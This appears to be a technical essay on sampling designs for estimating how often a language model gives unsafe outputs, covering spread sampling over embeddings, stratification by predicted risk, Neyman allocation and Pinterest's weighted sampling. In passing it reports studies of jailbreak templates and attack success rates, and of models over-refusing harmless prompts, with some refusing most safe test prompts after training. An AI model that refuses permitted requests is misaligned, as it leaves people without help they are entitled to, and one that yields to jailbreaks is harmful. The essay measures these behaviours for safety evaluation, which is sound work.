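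Labels such as language or harm category can be added as indicator coordinates, equal to w for prompts with the label and 0 for the rest. Two prompts with different labels then differ on two indicators, which adds 2w² to their squared distance. The squared distance between unit-length embeddings is at most 4, so if w is above 1.42, a prompt's nearest neighbour always has the same label as long as any undecided prompt with that label remains. The sample then contains roughly the right number of prompts from each language and is also spread within each language. With a smaller w, the label still affects the distance, but a prompt's nearest neighbour can have a different label. If the totals have to match closely, the alternative is to balance the sample with the local cube method.

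Adding a label is only worthwhile if the outcome differs between its values. Ayyad and colleagues found that grouping software tasks by repository barely reduced the error compared with drawing tasks at random. Grouping by both repository and past results gave worse estimates than grouping by past results alone. With a sample of 5% of the tasks, the typical error rose from 7.5 to 8.3 percentage points in tests with different models. They think this happened because the combined groups were too small to sample in proportion. The local pivotal method should be less affected, because it doesn't need a whole number of draws from each group.

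### How many dimensions to keep

The 2026 simulation by Robertson and colleagues drew samples of 50 from 1,000 points spread evenly over a cube. It gives an idea of how much extra dimensions reduce the gain in spatial balance. The table shows the spatial imbalance B of two designs relative to simple random sampling, where 1 means no improvement. The last two columns are calculations explained below.

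| Features | Imbalance, local pivotal method | Imbalance, pairwise exchange | Share of each feature's range covered by a neighbourhood of 20 points | Variance ratio for a linear outcome, local pivotal method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 14% | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 46% | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 68% | 0.36 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 82% | 0.53 |

Pairwise exchange is much better than the local pivotal method in two dimensions but hardly any better in twenty, so a more elaborate design doesn't solve the problem. In a sample of 50 from 1,000, each sampled point represents 20. If the points are evenly spread, a cube that holds 20 of them has a side s, as a fraction of each feature's range, with s^d = 1/50, where d is the number of features. With two features, s is 0.14, so the 20 points have similar values on both. With twenty features, s is 0.82, so the 20 points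 cover most of the range of every feature and have little in common. A larger sample hardly helps, because s is still 0.73 with 500 draws, and reducing it to 0.5 would take 2^20 draws, or about a million.

Distances between points also become more alike as the number of features, d, grows. The squared distance between two random points is a sum of d independent terms, so its average grows in proportion to d but its standard deviation only in proportion to √d. For evenly spread points, the standard deviation is √(1.4/d) times the average, which is 84% with two features, 26% with twenty and 4% with 768. Among 1,000 points in two dimensions, a point's nearest neighbour is typically about 3% as far away as a random point. In twenty dimensions it is more than half as far away, so a sample that avoids nearest neighbours gains little.

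The simulation did not include an outcome, but Robertson and colleagues also reported the error in the estimated feature totals. The last column gives the square of this error's ratio to the error under simple random sampling, which approximates the variance ratio for an outcome that rises linearly with one of the features. These figures are less discouraging than the imbalance. Even with twenty features, the local pivotal method would remove almost half of the variance of such an outcome. Spreading the sample can still reduce the variance from a broad trend when neighbourhoods are large, but not the variance from a small pocket of unsafe prompts.

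Real embeddings vary less evenly than these points, which should help. One way to measure the unevenness starts from the principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the pool varies along them. If λ_k is the variance along the k-th direction, the effective number of dimensions is

(Σ λ_k)² / Σ λ_k²

This gives 768 when all 768 variances are equal, but only about 32 when the variance along the k-th direction is proportional to 1/k. For bell-shaped data, the standard deviation of the squared distance would be 5% of its average in the first case and 25% in the second.

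Thirty-two is still more than the twenty at which most of the spatial advantage had disappeared. But the thirty-two describes the overall shape of the pool and misses tight groups. Five rewordings of one request, for example, will be each other's nearest neighbours in almost any number of dimensions. The evaluator can test a particular pool without any judgements by drawing a few hundred trial samples with the local pivotal method and a few hundred with simple random sampling, then comparing their average B.

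Evaluators usually reduce an embedding by keeping its first few principal components. These are the directions in which the prompts differ most, but they need not be related to risk. In a mixed pool, they may separate German from English and computer code from prose. The difference between asking how to recognise a phishing email and asking how to write one could easily lie in the 10% of the variance that the evaluator discards. The sample would then be spread over that difference no more evenly than a simple random sample.

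Other reductions have different weaknesses. A random projection replaces the coordinates with a smaller number of random combinations of them. It roughly preserves all the distances, including their poor contrast, so it mainly saves computing time. Matryoshka representation learning, which Nomic Embed v1.5 uses, trains an embedding model so that the first part of the vector works as a shorter embedding. The shorter embedding still reflects general similarity of meaning. A reduction has to use outcomes to keep the directions that matter for risk.

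### Topics or predicted outcomes

Suppose the evaluator divides the pool into groups and draws from each in proportion to its size. Let p_i be the chance that prompt i produces an unsafe output. Generation noise is the same for any grouping, so the choice of groups matters only through the variance of p_i within them, and the best groups contain prompts with similar p_i. If the evaluator knew every p_i, no other feature of the prompts, including topic, would matter for forming the groups. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) proves the corresponding result for the best possible prediction of p_i from the known features, and notes that k-means clustering on that prediction minimises its within-group variance. An accurate prediction also replaces hundreds of coordinates with one, so the sample no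 longer has to be spread over many dimensions.

Real predictions are imperfect, so whether they beat topics has to be tested. I would count only comparisons of topic groups with predictions as direct evidence, and none of those measured unsafe outputs.

These studies measured accuracy, essay quality or computing speed, mostly with outcomes far more common than 2%, so the sizes of their gains do not apply to unsafe-output rates.

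Fogliato and colleagues estimated the accuracy of CLIP, a model that classifies images, on a large set of benchmark tasks. They divided each task's images into ten strata with k-means and sampled in proportion to stratum size. Strata based on CLIP's own confidence were generally more efficient than strata based on its image embeddings, and strata based on a larger CLIP model's predictions were better still. With the larger model, the mean squared error ranged from about a tenth of that under simple random sampling to no improvement. On the task where the error did not fall, the predictions for right and wrong answers mostly overlapped. Adjusting the predictions to match observed accuracy did not change the strata, so for proportional sampling a surrogate only has to rank the items well.

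Ayyad and colleagues made the comparison with newer systems. They used a tenth of the software tasks in a pool to estimate the share of the pool that an agent would solve, and did this for 1,000 artificial pools of 250 tasks each. In one test they changed the model behind the agent between runs, and in the other they changed the whole agent. The table gives the typical error in percentage points.

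| How the method chooses tasks | Error, new model | Error, new agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| At random within each repository | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| By embeddings alone, fixed choice | 6.3 | 5.7 |
| At random within clusters of embeddings | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| At random within groups with the same number of past successes | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Nearest to the average embedding of each past-success group, fixed choice | 4.3 | 4.0 |

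Past results beat embeddings alone in both tests, even when the results came from different agents. Combining the two gave the lowest error, but that method always picks the same tasks. It therefore has no inclusion probabilities, so the Horvitz–Thompson estimator doesn't apply, and repeating the selection can't correct a bad choice. When Ayyad and colleagues used embeddings only to shortlist tasks and then drew from the shortlist at random, the errors were 5.7 and 5.5 points, worse than with past results alone. They didn't test a random sample spread over the embedding within each group, which the local pivotal method would provide.

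Topics can work well when the outcome depends on them. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (Wang, Whitworth and colleagues, 2025) measured how relevant search results were to users' queries. Stratifying by the query's subject and popularity reduced the standard deviation from 0.184 to 0.096 with 2,000 queries, a variance ratio of about 0.27, though part of this gain may come from sampling some strata more heavily. Clusters from BERTopic, a tool that groups texts by their embeddings, reduced the variance even more, but Wang and colleagues chose the subject labels because they were easier to integrate with existing systems. Earlier work at Pinterest had found that most of the variation in relevance was between queries, largely because of subject and popularity. A safety pool would need a similarly strong link between topic and unsafe output, which a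 sensitive topic doesn't provide when 85% of its answers are safe.

### When the estimate already uses the predictions

An evaluator with predictions for the whole pool can also use them in the estimate, by averaging the predictions over the pool and adding the average error in the sample. Only the errors then contribute to the variance, so the best coordinates predict where the surrogate is wrong and in which direction.

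In *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026) tested this on 25,996 student essays, using ChatGPT's scores to predict human scores (correlation 0.67). They formed eight strata from four levels of predicted score and two levels of essay length, then sampled 30% of the essays. ChatGPT's scores were too high in every stratum, by about 0.6 points for long essays with low predicted scores but 3.4 points for short essays with high ones. Sampling each stratum in proportion to its size reduced the variance by roughly 20% compared with simple random sampling, even though both estimates used the same predictions.

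That figure understates the benefit for a fixed pool. Mozer and colleagues treated the essays as a sample from a larger population, so some variance would remain even if people scored every essay. In their worked example, simple random sampling gave 2.55 times the variance of full scoring, and stratified sampling gave 1.93 times. Subtracting 1 from each leaves the variance due to sampling from the pool, which is 0.93/1.55, or 0.60, times as large with stratified sampling as with simple random sampling.

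In simulations by Mozer and colleagues, stratifying did not help when the surrogate's errors had no pattern, but it did little harm. They recommend stratifying first on the predicted score, because high predictions tend to be too high and low ones too low, and then adding a feature such as length that may indicate where the surrogate is less accurate. A safety classifier's errors are likely to follow a similar pattern, with false alarms among the prompts it scores as risky and missed cases among the rest.

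### How good coordinates can still give bad estimates

*Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation* (Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the other results. It estimated how accurately DistilBERT, a small language model, classifies the sentiment of film reviews, using the model's confidence or the entropy of its predictions (a measure of uncertainty) to guide seven sampling methods. Simple random sampling gave some of the most accurate estimates, and stratified sampling gave the least accurate.

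The likely cause is the oversampling of uncertain reviews rather than the coordinate itself. With 200 reviews drawn from a set of 50,000 and confidence as the guide, the stratified samples contained 79 misclassified reviews on average, compared with 22 under simple random sampling. The model misclassified only 11% of the whole set, so the stratified design must have drawn uncertain reviews far more often than their share. This helps find failures, but it makes the weights uneven and can increase the variance. Asgari and colleagues repeated each experiment only 30 times, so small differences between the better methods mean little.

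*CPU Simulation Using Two-Phase Stratified Sampling* (Ekman, 2026) reports a similar failure in processor design, where engineers simulate short stretches of a program to estimate how fast the whole program will run. A common method records which blocks of code each stretch executes, clusters these profiles with k-means and simulates one stretch per cluster. With 20 clusters and a random draw from each, the margin of error was wider than under simple random sampling for about half of the ten programs tested. For one of them, a compiler, it exceeded 70% in the worst case, compared with a little over 30% under simple random sampling. Clustering the stretches by their measured performance on an older processor design gave margins below 10% for most programs.

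Code profiles still reduced the sample needed when Ekman drew several stretches from each cluster. For a margin of error up to 50% wider than that of a random sample of 24,079 stretches, simple random sampling would need about 10,700 stretches, while clustering by code profile needed 6,818 and clustering by measured performance needed 1,917. The main problem with one draw per cluster was probably that k-means clusters differ in size, which makes the weights uneven. The local pivotal method avoids uneven weights.

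### A rule for choosing

The evidence favours predictions of the outcome over general similarity of meaning, with the embedding in a supporting role. An evaluator can work down this list and stop at the first case that applies:

1. Earlier models' results or a surrogate's predictions exist for the whole pool. Turn them into one estimated probability per prompt and make it the main coordinate. Add the unit-length embedding at a smaller scale, so that it separates prompts with similar predictions.
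2. Judgements exist for only part of the pool, or for a similar one. Train a simple classifier to predict them from the embedding, apply it to every prompt, and continue as in the first case.
3. No judgements exist, but the pool contains many families of reworded prompts, with about N/n or more members each. Use the full embedding, because distances within a family remain small in any number of dimensions.
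4. None of these applies. Keep five to ten principal components without standardising them, and add language and harm category as labels or balancing variables.

The limit of five to ten components is a judgement call based on the simulation, in which the local pivotal method still had a clear advantage with five features and a modest one with ten. When old judgements are available, the choice between close alternatives should be based on R, computed on prompts the classifier did not see in training.

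In the baseline pool, a sensitive topic contained 2,000 prompts and accounted for 300 of the 400 unsafe outputs, so spreading could remove 10% of the variance. Suppose a surrogate instead flags 600 prompts, including the 300 that produced those outputs. Half of its flags are false alarms and it misses a quarter of the unsafe outputs, but R rises from 11% to 38%, and perfect spreading would remove 36% of the variance. The surrogate may become less accurate when the target model changes. That would reduce the gain without biasing the estimate, as Dobi and colleagues found when they degraded the risk score in their simulation of content sampling.

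## Prompts that lie close together but differ in risk

A surrogate predicts risk, but distances in a general embedding mostly reflect subject and wording. Whether an output is unsafe also depends on what the user wants, details of phrasing, earlier turns in the conversation, and the model. Much of the evidence on these effects comes from counting refusals. Refusals are easy to detect but only loosely related to the unsafe-output rate, because a model that mistakenly refuses a harmless question still produces a safe output.

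### Similar wording, different intent

*aiXamine* (2025), which describes a set of safety tests, gives "how to kill a Python process" as an example of a harmless question that a model might refuse. Replacing the process with a person completely changes the intent but keeps most of the wording. Researchers build contrast sets from such prompts to check whether a model reacts to the intent or only to alarming words. XSTest, a widely used contrast set, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones built on the same sentence patterns. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) describes a newer set, in which many of the unsafe prompts come from removing or changing whatever made a safe prompt safe.

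Models can treat the two halves of a pair very differently. For *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,539 test pairs about politics, each with a request for something like targeted propaganda and a harmless request on the same topic. After training that included other such pairs, the open model Qwen3-8B refused 88% of the harmful requests and 4% of the harmless ones. Refusing the harmful request and answering the harmless one are both safe outputs, so this gap in refusals is less of a problem for a spread sample than it seems. The outcomes differ only when the model complies with the harmful request. That could happen often before training, when the model refused only 9% of harmful political prompts in a related test set.

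Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested software that uses embeddings to check whether a rewritten instruction keeps its meaning. The software missed all 56 changes of meaning that Frias tried. An instruction to withhold a study drug from certain patients and an instruction to administer it had a cosine similarity of 0.96. The similarity scores were least informative for weakened obligations, such as "must" becoming "should", and for changed quantities. A question about a normal dose of a medicine and one about ten times that dose could therefore be near neighbours.

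The reason is that reversing an instruction often changes only one word, while restating it faithfully changes most of its words. In Frias's texts, a typical reversal shared 72% of its distinct words with the original, and a full restatement shared 6%. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that had equal word overlap, the two best of nine embedding set-ups ranked the paraphrase closer to the original 79% to 90% of the time. So some embeddings capture the difference in meaning, but differences in wording usually outweigh it. These results come from only ten pairs per condition.

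### Negation

"The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" are also close together but opposite in meaning. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, took sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity and checked whether the first sentence was closer to the second or to its own negation. The negation was closer in 99% of cases when the second sentence was about something else, 52% when the two sentences were roughly equivalent, and about 23% when they had nearly the same meaning.

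Selecting a prompt for a spread sample would therefore often make its negation less likely to be selected. This does no harm if the target model gives both the same kind of answer. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) asked models whether they agreed with statements about what someone should or should not do. With "should", open models endorsed the action 29% of the time, close to the rate for commercial models. With "should not", open models rejected the statement, and so in effect endorsed the action, 80% of the time. Commercial models did this far less often. Adding "not" can therefore change the outcome much more for one model than for another.

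### Small changes that flip a refusal

Models sometimes respond differently to prompts that have the same intent but different wording. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) asked for local services in several phrasings. Models never refused when the prompt asked for a list, but for doctors and nursing homes they refused 64% to 84% of requests for advice or for someone to trust.

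*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) added a sentence to each request to say that it came from a lawyer or a supreme court. Small models refused far more often with the sentence than without it. One of them, Apertus, refused 34 of 200 requests with one version of the lawyer sentence and 57 with a paraphrase of it.

All these refusals are safe outputs, so they don't raise the unsafe-output rate. But a similar change of phrasing in a harmful request could determine whether the model refuses or complies. Even identical prompts, which are at a distance of zero, can produce different outcomes. *The Instability of Safety* looked at 454 combinations of prompt and model in which the model had complied at least once. The median number of attempts expected before the first compliance was two, so in about half of these combinations the model had roughly a 50% or higher chance of complying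 on each attempt.

### Templates, languages, earlier turns and tools

Many pools contain prompts built from a shared template, such as a long customer-service introduction followed by one question. Suppose an embedding model averages over the tokens of a prompt, and the template accounts for 270 of 300 tokens. As a simplification, treat the template and the question as unrelated directions of length one, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Two prompts with the same template and unrelated questions then have a cosine similarity of

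0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.99

Two prompts with the same question and unrelated templates have a similarity of 0.01, so the sample would be spread over templates and hardly at all over questions. Truncation can make this worse. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) tests two sentence encoders, which truncate prompts at 256 and 384 tokens. If the question follows a template of 400 tokens, both encoders cut it off, and all prompts with that template get the same vector. The remedy, as with a long system prompt, is to replace the template with a label.

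The template label is worth keeping because templates can affect risk. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) used 1,212 adversarial prompts, each combining one of 300 harmful requests with one of 91 templates. Some templates were effective against models in general, and some requests were generally harder to refuse. Particular combinations also had effects beyond those of the template and request individually, which separate labels for the two would not capture.

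Multilingual embedding models are usually designed to place translations close together, but a language model's safety behaviour may not carry over from one language to another. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) compared 1,448 pairs of answers from cases in which the model had called a tool. When the instructions asked for English, 48.7% of answers were harmful, compared with 54.1% when they asked for the language of the retrieved page. The rate rose for Chinese, Hindi and Igbo but fell for Swahili. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that one model, AfriqueQwen, complied with harmful instructions most noticeably in English. The less common languages in a pool are therefore not necessarily the risky ones.

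The effect of training can also depend on a prompt's length. López-Ávila and colleagues found that training on prompts with controlled lengths produced more refusals of harmful political requests than training on prompts of natural length. The gap was largest for requests of two to eight words. An embedding may place a short request beside a longer one with the same content, even if the model has learned to refuse only the longer one.

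If the evaluator embeds only the last turn of a conversation, "Yes, send it to everyone" gets the same vector whether "it" is a party invitation or a list of customers' addresses. The risk of a prompt also depends on which tools the model has. "Clean up the old records" is harmless for a chatbot that can only write text, but an agent with database access could delete something important. The evaluator can add the available tools as labels too.

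### A pool made entirely of contrast pairs

The worst case for a spread sample is easy to calculate. Suppose a pool of N prompts consists of N/2 pairs. The two prompts in each pair lie very close together, and different pairs lie far apart. One prompt in each pair gets an unsafe output and the other gets a safe one, so the true rate is 50%. The evaluator samples at most half of the pool.

Under the local pivotal method, every marker starts at f. When the two members of a pair compete, their markers add up to 2f, which is at most 1. One member takes the whole sum and the other drops out, each with probability 1/2. The survivors of different pairs then compete with each other. Their positions are practically the same whichever member of each pair survived, so this later competition does not favour safe or unsafe prompts. Each of the n prompts in the final sample is therefore unsafe with probability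 1/2, independently of the others, as in n coin tosses:

Var(θ̂) = 0.25 / n

This holds for the LPM1 variant, which always settles a pair internally first. LPM2 can occasionally let both members in, which lowers the variance slightly. For simple random sampling, the usual formula gives

Var(θ̂) ≈ 0.25 (1 − f) / n

The variance ratio is 1/(1 − f). With 500 judgements, the standard errors in percentage points are:

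| Prompts in the pool | Sampling fraction | Simple random sampling | Local pivotal method | Variance ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 | 2.5% | 2.21 | 2.24 | 1.03 |
| 10,000 | 5% | 2.18 | 2.24 | 1.05 |
| 2,500 | 20% | 2.00 | 2.24 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 1.58 | 2.24 | 2.00 |

When simple random sampling draws 500 of 1,000 prompts, it draws both members of about 125 pairs. Each of these pairs contributes exactly one unsafe output, so it adds no chance variation of its own. The local pivotal method draws only one member of each pair, so it lacks this advantage. The difference is small at lower sampling fractions, where simple random sampling rarely draws both members of a pair.

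The estimate stays unbiased in all four rows, so the mismatch only reduces the gain or turns it into a loss. In the baseline, where the loss is at most 2% of the variance, the evaluator is more likely to just miss out on the expected improvement.

Spreading the sample also doesn't make isolated failures easier to find. In the baseline, every prompt has a 2.5% chance of selection, so either design misses a single unsafe prompt 97.5% of the time. For five unsafe rewordings of one request, spreading lowers the chance of missing all of them only from 88.1% to 87.5%. For groups of about 40, it lowers that chance from 36% to almost zero.

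Contrast pairs are more of a concern in large generated pools, since pools made entirely of pairs are usually small enough to run in full. If the prompts were labeled as intended to be harmful or harmless when they were generated, the evaluator can add that label as a heavily weighted coordinate. This would remove nearly all the sampling error in the artificial pool above, but the label is much less informative in a real pool because models refuse most harmful requests.

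### Each model has its own map of failures

A prompt's risk depends on the model, and training can greatly change which regions of a pool contain unsafe outputs. López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political requests. Its average unsafe-output rate on three general safety benchmarks fell from 26.3% to 0.14%, although the training data covered only politics. The same training raised refusals of XSTest's safe prompts from 2% to 74%. Training can also reduce refusals. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a model refused 59% of XSTest's unsafe prompts before fine-tuning and 17% afterward.

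Suppose the developer in the baseline case trains the model on the sensitive topic. Unsafe outputs on that topic fall from 300 to 30, while the other 100 remain scattered across the rest of the pool. The unsafe rate is now 1.5% on the topic and 0.56% elsewhere. Spreading the sample across topics could remove 10% of the variance before the training, but only about 0.1% afterwards. This pattern may be common, since developers find and fix concentrated failures more easily than scattered ones.

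The map can change even without any deliberate change to the training. Chang and colleagues trained 150 small models from 25 sets of pretraining data, using three random seeds for pretraining and two for the safety training that followed. They ran each model 20 times on 3,212 adversarial prompts and compared how often two models failed to refuse each prompt. The average correlations, corrected for sampling noise, were:

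| What differs between the two models | Correlation across prompts |
| --- | --- |
| Only the order of examples in safety training | 0.984 |
| The random seed for pretraining | 0.811 |
| The seed and the pretraining data | 0.779 |

Repeating pretraining with a new seed thus changed the map almost as much as changing both the seed and the data. Still, with a correlation of 0.811, one model's results could predict about two thirds of the variance between prompts in the other's refusal rates. The tenth of prompts that most often got past one model got past a model with a different seed 93% as often. These results cover only refusals by models with about a billion parameters, and larger models may differ.

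In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) ran seven open models on the same 6,000 prompts and counted the harmful responses. At least one model gave a harmful response to 509 of the prompts. Exactly one model did so for 159, and all seven did for only 18. These counts imply considerable overlap between the models' failures. There were 1,535 harmful responses in total, and the 332 prompts on which two to six models failed account for 1,250 of them, or almost four each. For an average harmful response, therefore, at least 45% of the other six models also failed on the same prompt, compared with an overall failure rate of 3.7%.

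An earlier model's failures are therefore a useful but imperfect guide to the next model's. They are probably most useful when both models share a pretraining run and their safety training is similar.

### Harm that follows topic

In some pools, topic does predict harm. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested seven models on adversarial prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. On average, attacks succeeded most often in HarmBench's misinformation and cybercrime categories, and harassment and bullying had the lowest success rate for every model. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) likewise found that the scenario in the prompt explained more of the variation in harm than the choice of model did. A stable ranking of categories makes harm category a reasonable label or balancing variable, but the gain from using it still depends on how high the rate is in the worst categories.

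Distances in an embedding can also identify harmful requests quite well. *NYUAD at ArGuard Shared Tasks* (2026) classified Arabic prompts by their average distance to the five nearest known unsafe prompts, with about 85% accuracy on a test set that was half safe and half unsafe. However, these labels describe the prompts, and a model may give safe answers to nearly all the unsafe ones.

Kadadekar measured something closer to the unsafe-output rate by using human safety labels for responses in two public collections, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. A simple score computed from the prompt's embedding alone ranked a safe response above an unsafe one 68% to 73% of the time in BeaverTails and 74% to 83% in PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 50% for guessing. Some topics clearly drew more unsafe responses than others. When Kadadekar kept only prompts that had received both a safe and an unsafe response,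 the score's accuracy fell to between 52% and 55% in BeaverTails and to exactly 50% in PKU-SafeRLHF. The prompt's embedding can capture differences in average risk between prompts, but it cannot explain why the same prompt gets a safe response one time and an unsafe one another.

### What only the response reveals

The response's embedding contains some of that missing information. On the prompts with both kinds of response, a classifier trained on the response embeddings ranked the responses correctly 63% to 70% of the time in BeaverTails and 73% to 84% in PKU-SafeRLHF. *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics* (2026) found that adding the prompt to the response hardly helped. Accuracy rose from 89.6% to 89.7% in one test of 710 examples.

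Mishra and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how much this helps sampling. The table shows the value of (1 − R)/(1 − θ) when their test cases are divided into flagged and unflagged groups, assuming a sample spread perfectly over the two groups. The first row uses the labels that came with the prompts, and the others use classifiers that Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned.

| What flags a case | Flagged cases with a harmful response | Harmful responses flagged | Variance removed |
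| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The source's "malicious" label | at most 7% | unknown | at most 3% |
| The classifier LAYA, from the prompt alone | 48% | 61% | 27% |
| The classifier Llama Guard, from prompt and response | 75% | 88% | 64% |

The first row shows that a prompt's apparent harmfulness may help little. Over half of the prompts carried the label, but at least 93% of the responses to those prompts were safe. This is partly because the label meant a prompt injection in two of the four sources and a direct harmful request in only one. The classifier in the second row did much better because it had learned from judged responses, though it might do worse on prompts from other sources. Training it specifically for prompts without responses might improve it.

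Evaluators can rarely use responses to decide which prompts to run, because responses exist only after the run. But when running the model costs little and human judgement costs a lot, they can run the whole pool, embed the responses, and spread the sample that people will judge across those embeddings. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*. They clustered a model's internal activations at the last token of its response, and the unsafe examples fell mostly into a few clusters. Unfamiliar harmless examples also fell into a few clusters, though different ones, so part of this pattern may reflect differences between the datasets.

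A partial response is a possible compromise. Mishra and colleagues' classifiers achieved about 85% to 95% of their full performance after reading the first 30% of a response. But generating that much of every response for a pool of 20,000 prompts takes about as many tokens as 6,000 full responses, twelve times as many as running the 500 sampled prompts. The model's internal state after reading a prompt takes less computation to obtain, because it requires no generated text. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) found that, in these internal states, harmless prompts that models tend to refuse lie closer to malicious prompts than ordinary prompts do. The states could therefore be better coordinates than a general embedding for predicting refusals, but using them would also place some harmless prompts closer to the unsafe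 ones.

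## Drawing prompts with higher expected risk more often

In the pool with a sensitive topic, the 2,000 sensitive prompts produced 300 of the 400 unsafe outputs, and the other 18,000 produced 100. A sample spread in proportion to the pool uses 450 of its 500 judgements on those 18,000, where only one output in 180 is unsafe, and removes about 10% of the variance. The evaluator can instead draw sensitive prompts more often, still dividing each outcome by its inclusion probability. This removes almost half of the variance if the sample is divided well between the two groups, but a poor division can increase the variance.

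### How many judgements each region should get

Suppose the evaluator divides the pool into regions and draws n_h of the N_h prompts in region h at random. If S_h is the standard deviation of the outcomes in that region, the variance of the estimated rate is

Var(θ̂) = Σ (N_h/N)² S_h² (1/n_h − 1/N_h), summing over the regions

One more judgement in region h lowers this by about (N_h/N)² S_h² / n_h². If the saving were larger in one region than in another, moving a judgement there would help, so the savings are equal at the best division. This gives a rule that statisticians call Neyman allocation, after Neyman's 1934 paper:

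n_h = n × N_h S_h / Σ N_j S_j

For outcomes of 0 and 1, S_h is √(p_h(1 − p_h)), where p_h is the region's unsafe rate. S_h is 0.357 in the sensitive region and 0.074 elsewhere. Multiplying each S_h by its region's size gives 714 and 1,338, so the sensitive region should get about 35% of the sample, or 174 prompts. Compared with simple random sampling, the variance falls by about 46% and the standard error falls from 0.62 to 0.45 percentage points. Simple random sampling would need about 930 judgements to reach the same standard error.

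The table shows other ways to divide the 500 judgements, ignoring the small correction for sampling without replacement. The weight is the number of pool prompts each sampled prompt represents.

| Share of the sample in the sensitive region | Unsafe outputs expected in the sample | Weight of a prompt from elsewhere | Variance ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% (proportional) | 10 | 40 | 0.90 |
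| 20% | 17 | 45 | 0.61 |
| 35% (Neyman) | 28 | 55 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 39 | 72 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 57 | 144 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 68 | 360 | 2.36 |

The evaluator doesn't need to hit the optimum exactly, since drawing anywhere from 20% to 50% of the prompts from the sensitive region removes at least 39% of the variance. The gain disappears at 75%, which is the region's share of the unsafe outputs. If every region carries some risk and the evaluator samples each in proportion to its number of unsafe outputs, the variance is θ(1 − θ)/n, the same as for independent random draws. The right density depends on the square root of the risk, so the evaluator should sample the sensitive region only about 4.8 times as densely as the rest, even though it is 27 times as risky.

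The number of unsafe outputs in the sample is therefore a poor measure of how well the sample estimates the rate. The 75% division yields twice as many unsafe outputs as the Neyman allocation, but its estimate of the rate is much less precise. The 75% division would be reasonable for an evaluator who mainly wants examples of failures to study.

### When the risk score is wrong

The evaluator has only a score that predicts risk, and the score may be out of date. In the earlier retraining example, unsafe outputs on the sensitive topic fell from 300 to 30. Compared with simple random sampling, an evaluator who still draws 35% of the sample from that topic now gets a variance 13% higher, and one who draws 75% gets a variance 2.8 times as high.

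The loss comes from unsafe outputs on prompts that the score rated as very low risk. As an extreme case, suppose a filter rates half of the baseline pool as harmless, and the evaluator gives each of those 10,000 prompts an inclusion probability of one in a thousand. About ten of them enter the sample, each with a weight of 1,000. If 100 of the pool's 400 unsafe outputs come from this half, about nine in ten samples contain none of them, and the estimates from those samples centre on 1.5% instead of 2%. In the remaining samples, each unsafe output from this half adds five percentage points to the estimate. Almost every individual estimate is therefore misleading, even though the estimator is unbiased.

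Averaging the score-based probabilities with equal ones protects against a wrong score. In the two-region pool, this puts about 22% of the sample in the sensitive region and removes 42% of the variance. After the retraining, the variance is about the same as under simple random sampling, instead of 13% higher. Averaging also keeps every inclusion probability at n/(2N) or above, so no weight exceeds twice what it would be under equal probabilities. Because the joint inclusion probabilities under the local pivotal method also never exceed π_i π_j, the variance is at most slightly more than twice that of simple random sampling, however wrong the score is.

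### Pinterest's daily measurement

Pinterest has used unequal probabilities in production for over a year, to estimate what share of views goes to content that violates its policies. Dobi and colleagues give each item i a sampling weight that combines its number of views c_i with a risk score s_i from the company's safety models:

w_i = c_i^ν × (s_i^γ + ε)

The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect selection, and both equal 1 in production. The small constant ε keeps every item's chance of being selected above zero. Items without a score get a substitute, such as the day's median, so new content can also enter the sample.

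On each of m draws, the chance of selecting item i is p_i = w_i / Σ w_j. The estimate is a ratio of two weighted sums:

θ̂_use = Σ (c_i y_i / p_i) / Σ (c_i / p_i), summing over the draws

With the production settings, the views cancel out of c_i / p_i, so each sampled item counts in proportion to 1/(s_i + ε), where s_i is its risk score. This formula assumes draws with replacement. The system can also sample without replacement from a stream too large to hold in memory. It computes −log(U_i)/w_i for each item, where U_i is a random number between 0 and 1, and keeps the m items with the smallest values. A prompt evaluator could use the same method on production logs, although the method doesn't spread the sample across the prompt space.

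In three policy areas, the share of violating items in the sample was 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as high as when sampling by views alone. Dobi and colleagues keep the actual rates confidential and don't report how much the production variance fell. More positives need not mean a more precise estimate, as the two-region table shows, so their simulation is better evidence. They created 300,000 items, of which 0.5% were violations, and drew 10,000. Raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the 95% interval by about 46%. Raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by about a further 15%. At γ = 4, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 because a few items with very large weights dominated every estimate.

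Pinterest's dashboards monitor this danger with the effective sample size, a measure of how uneven the weights are:

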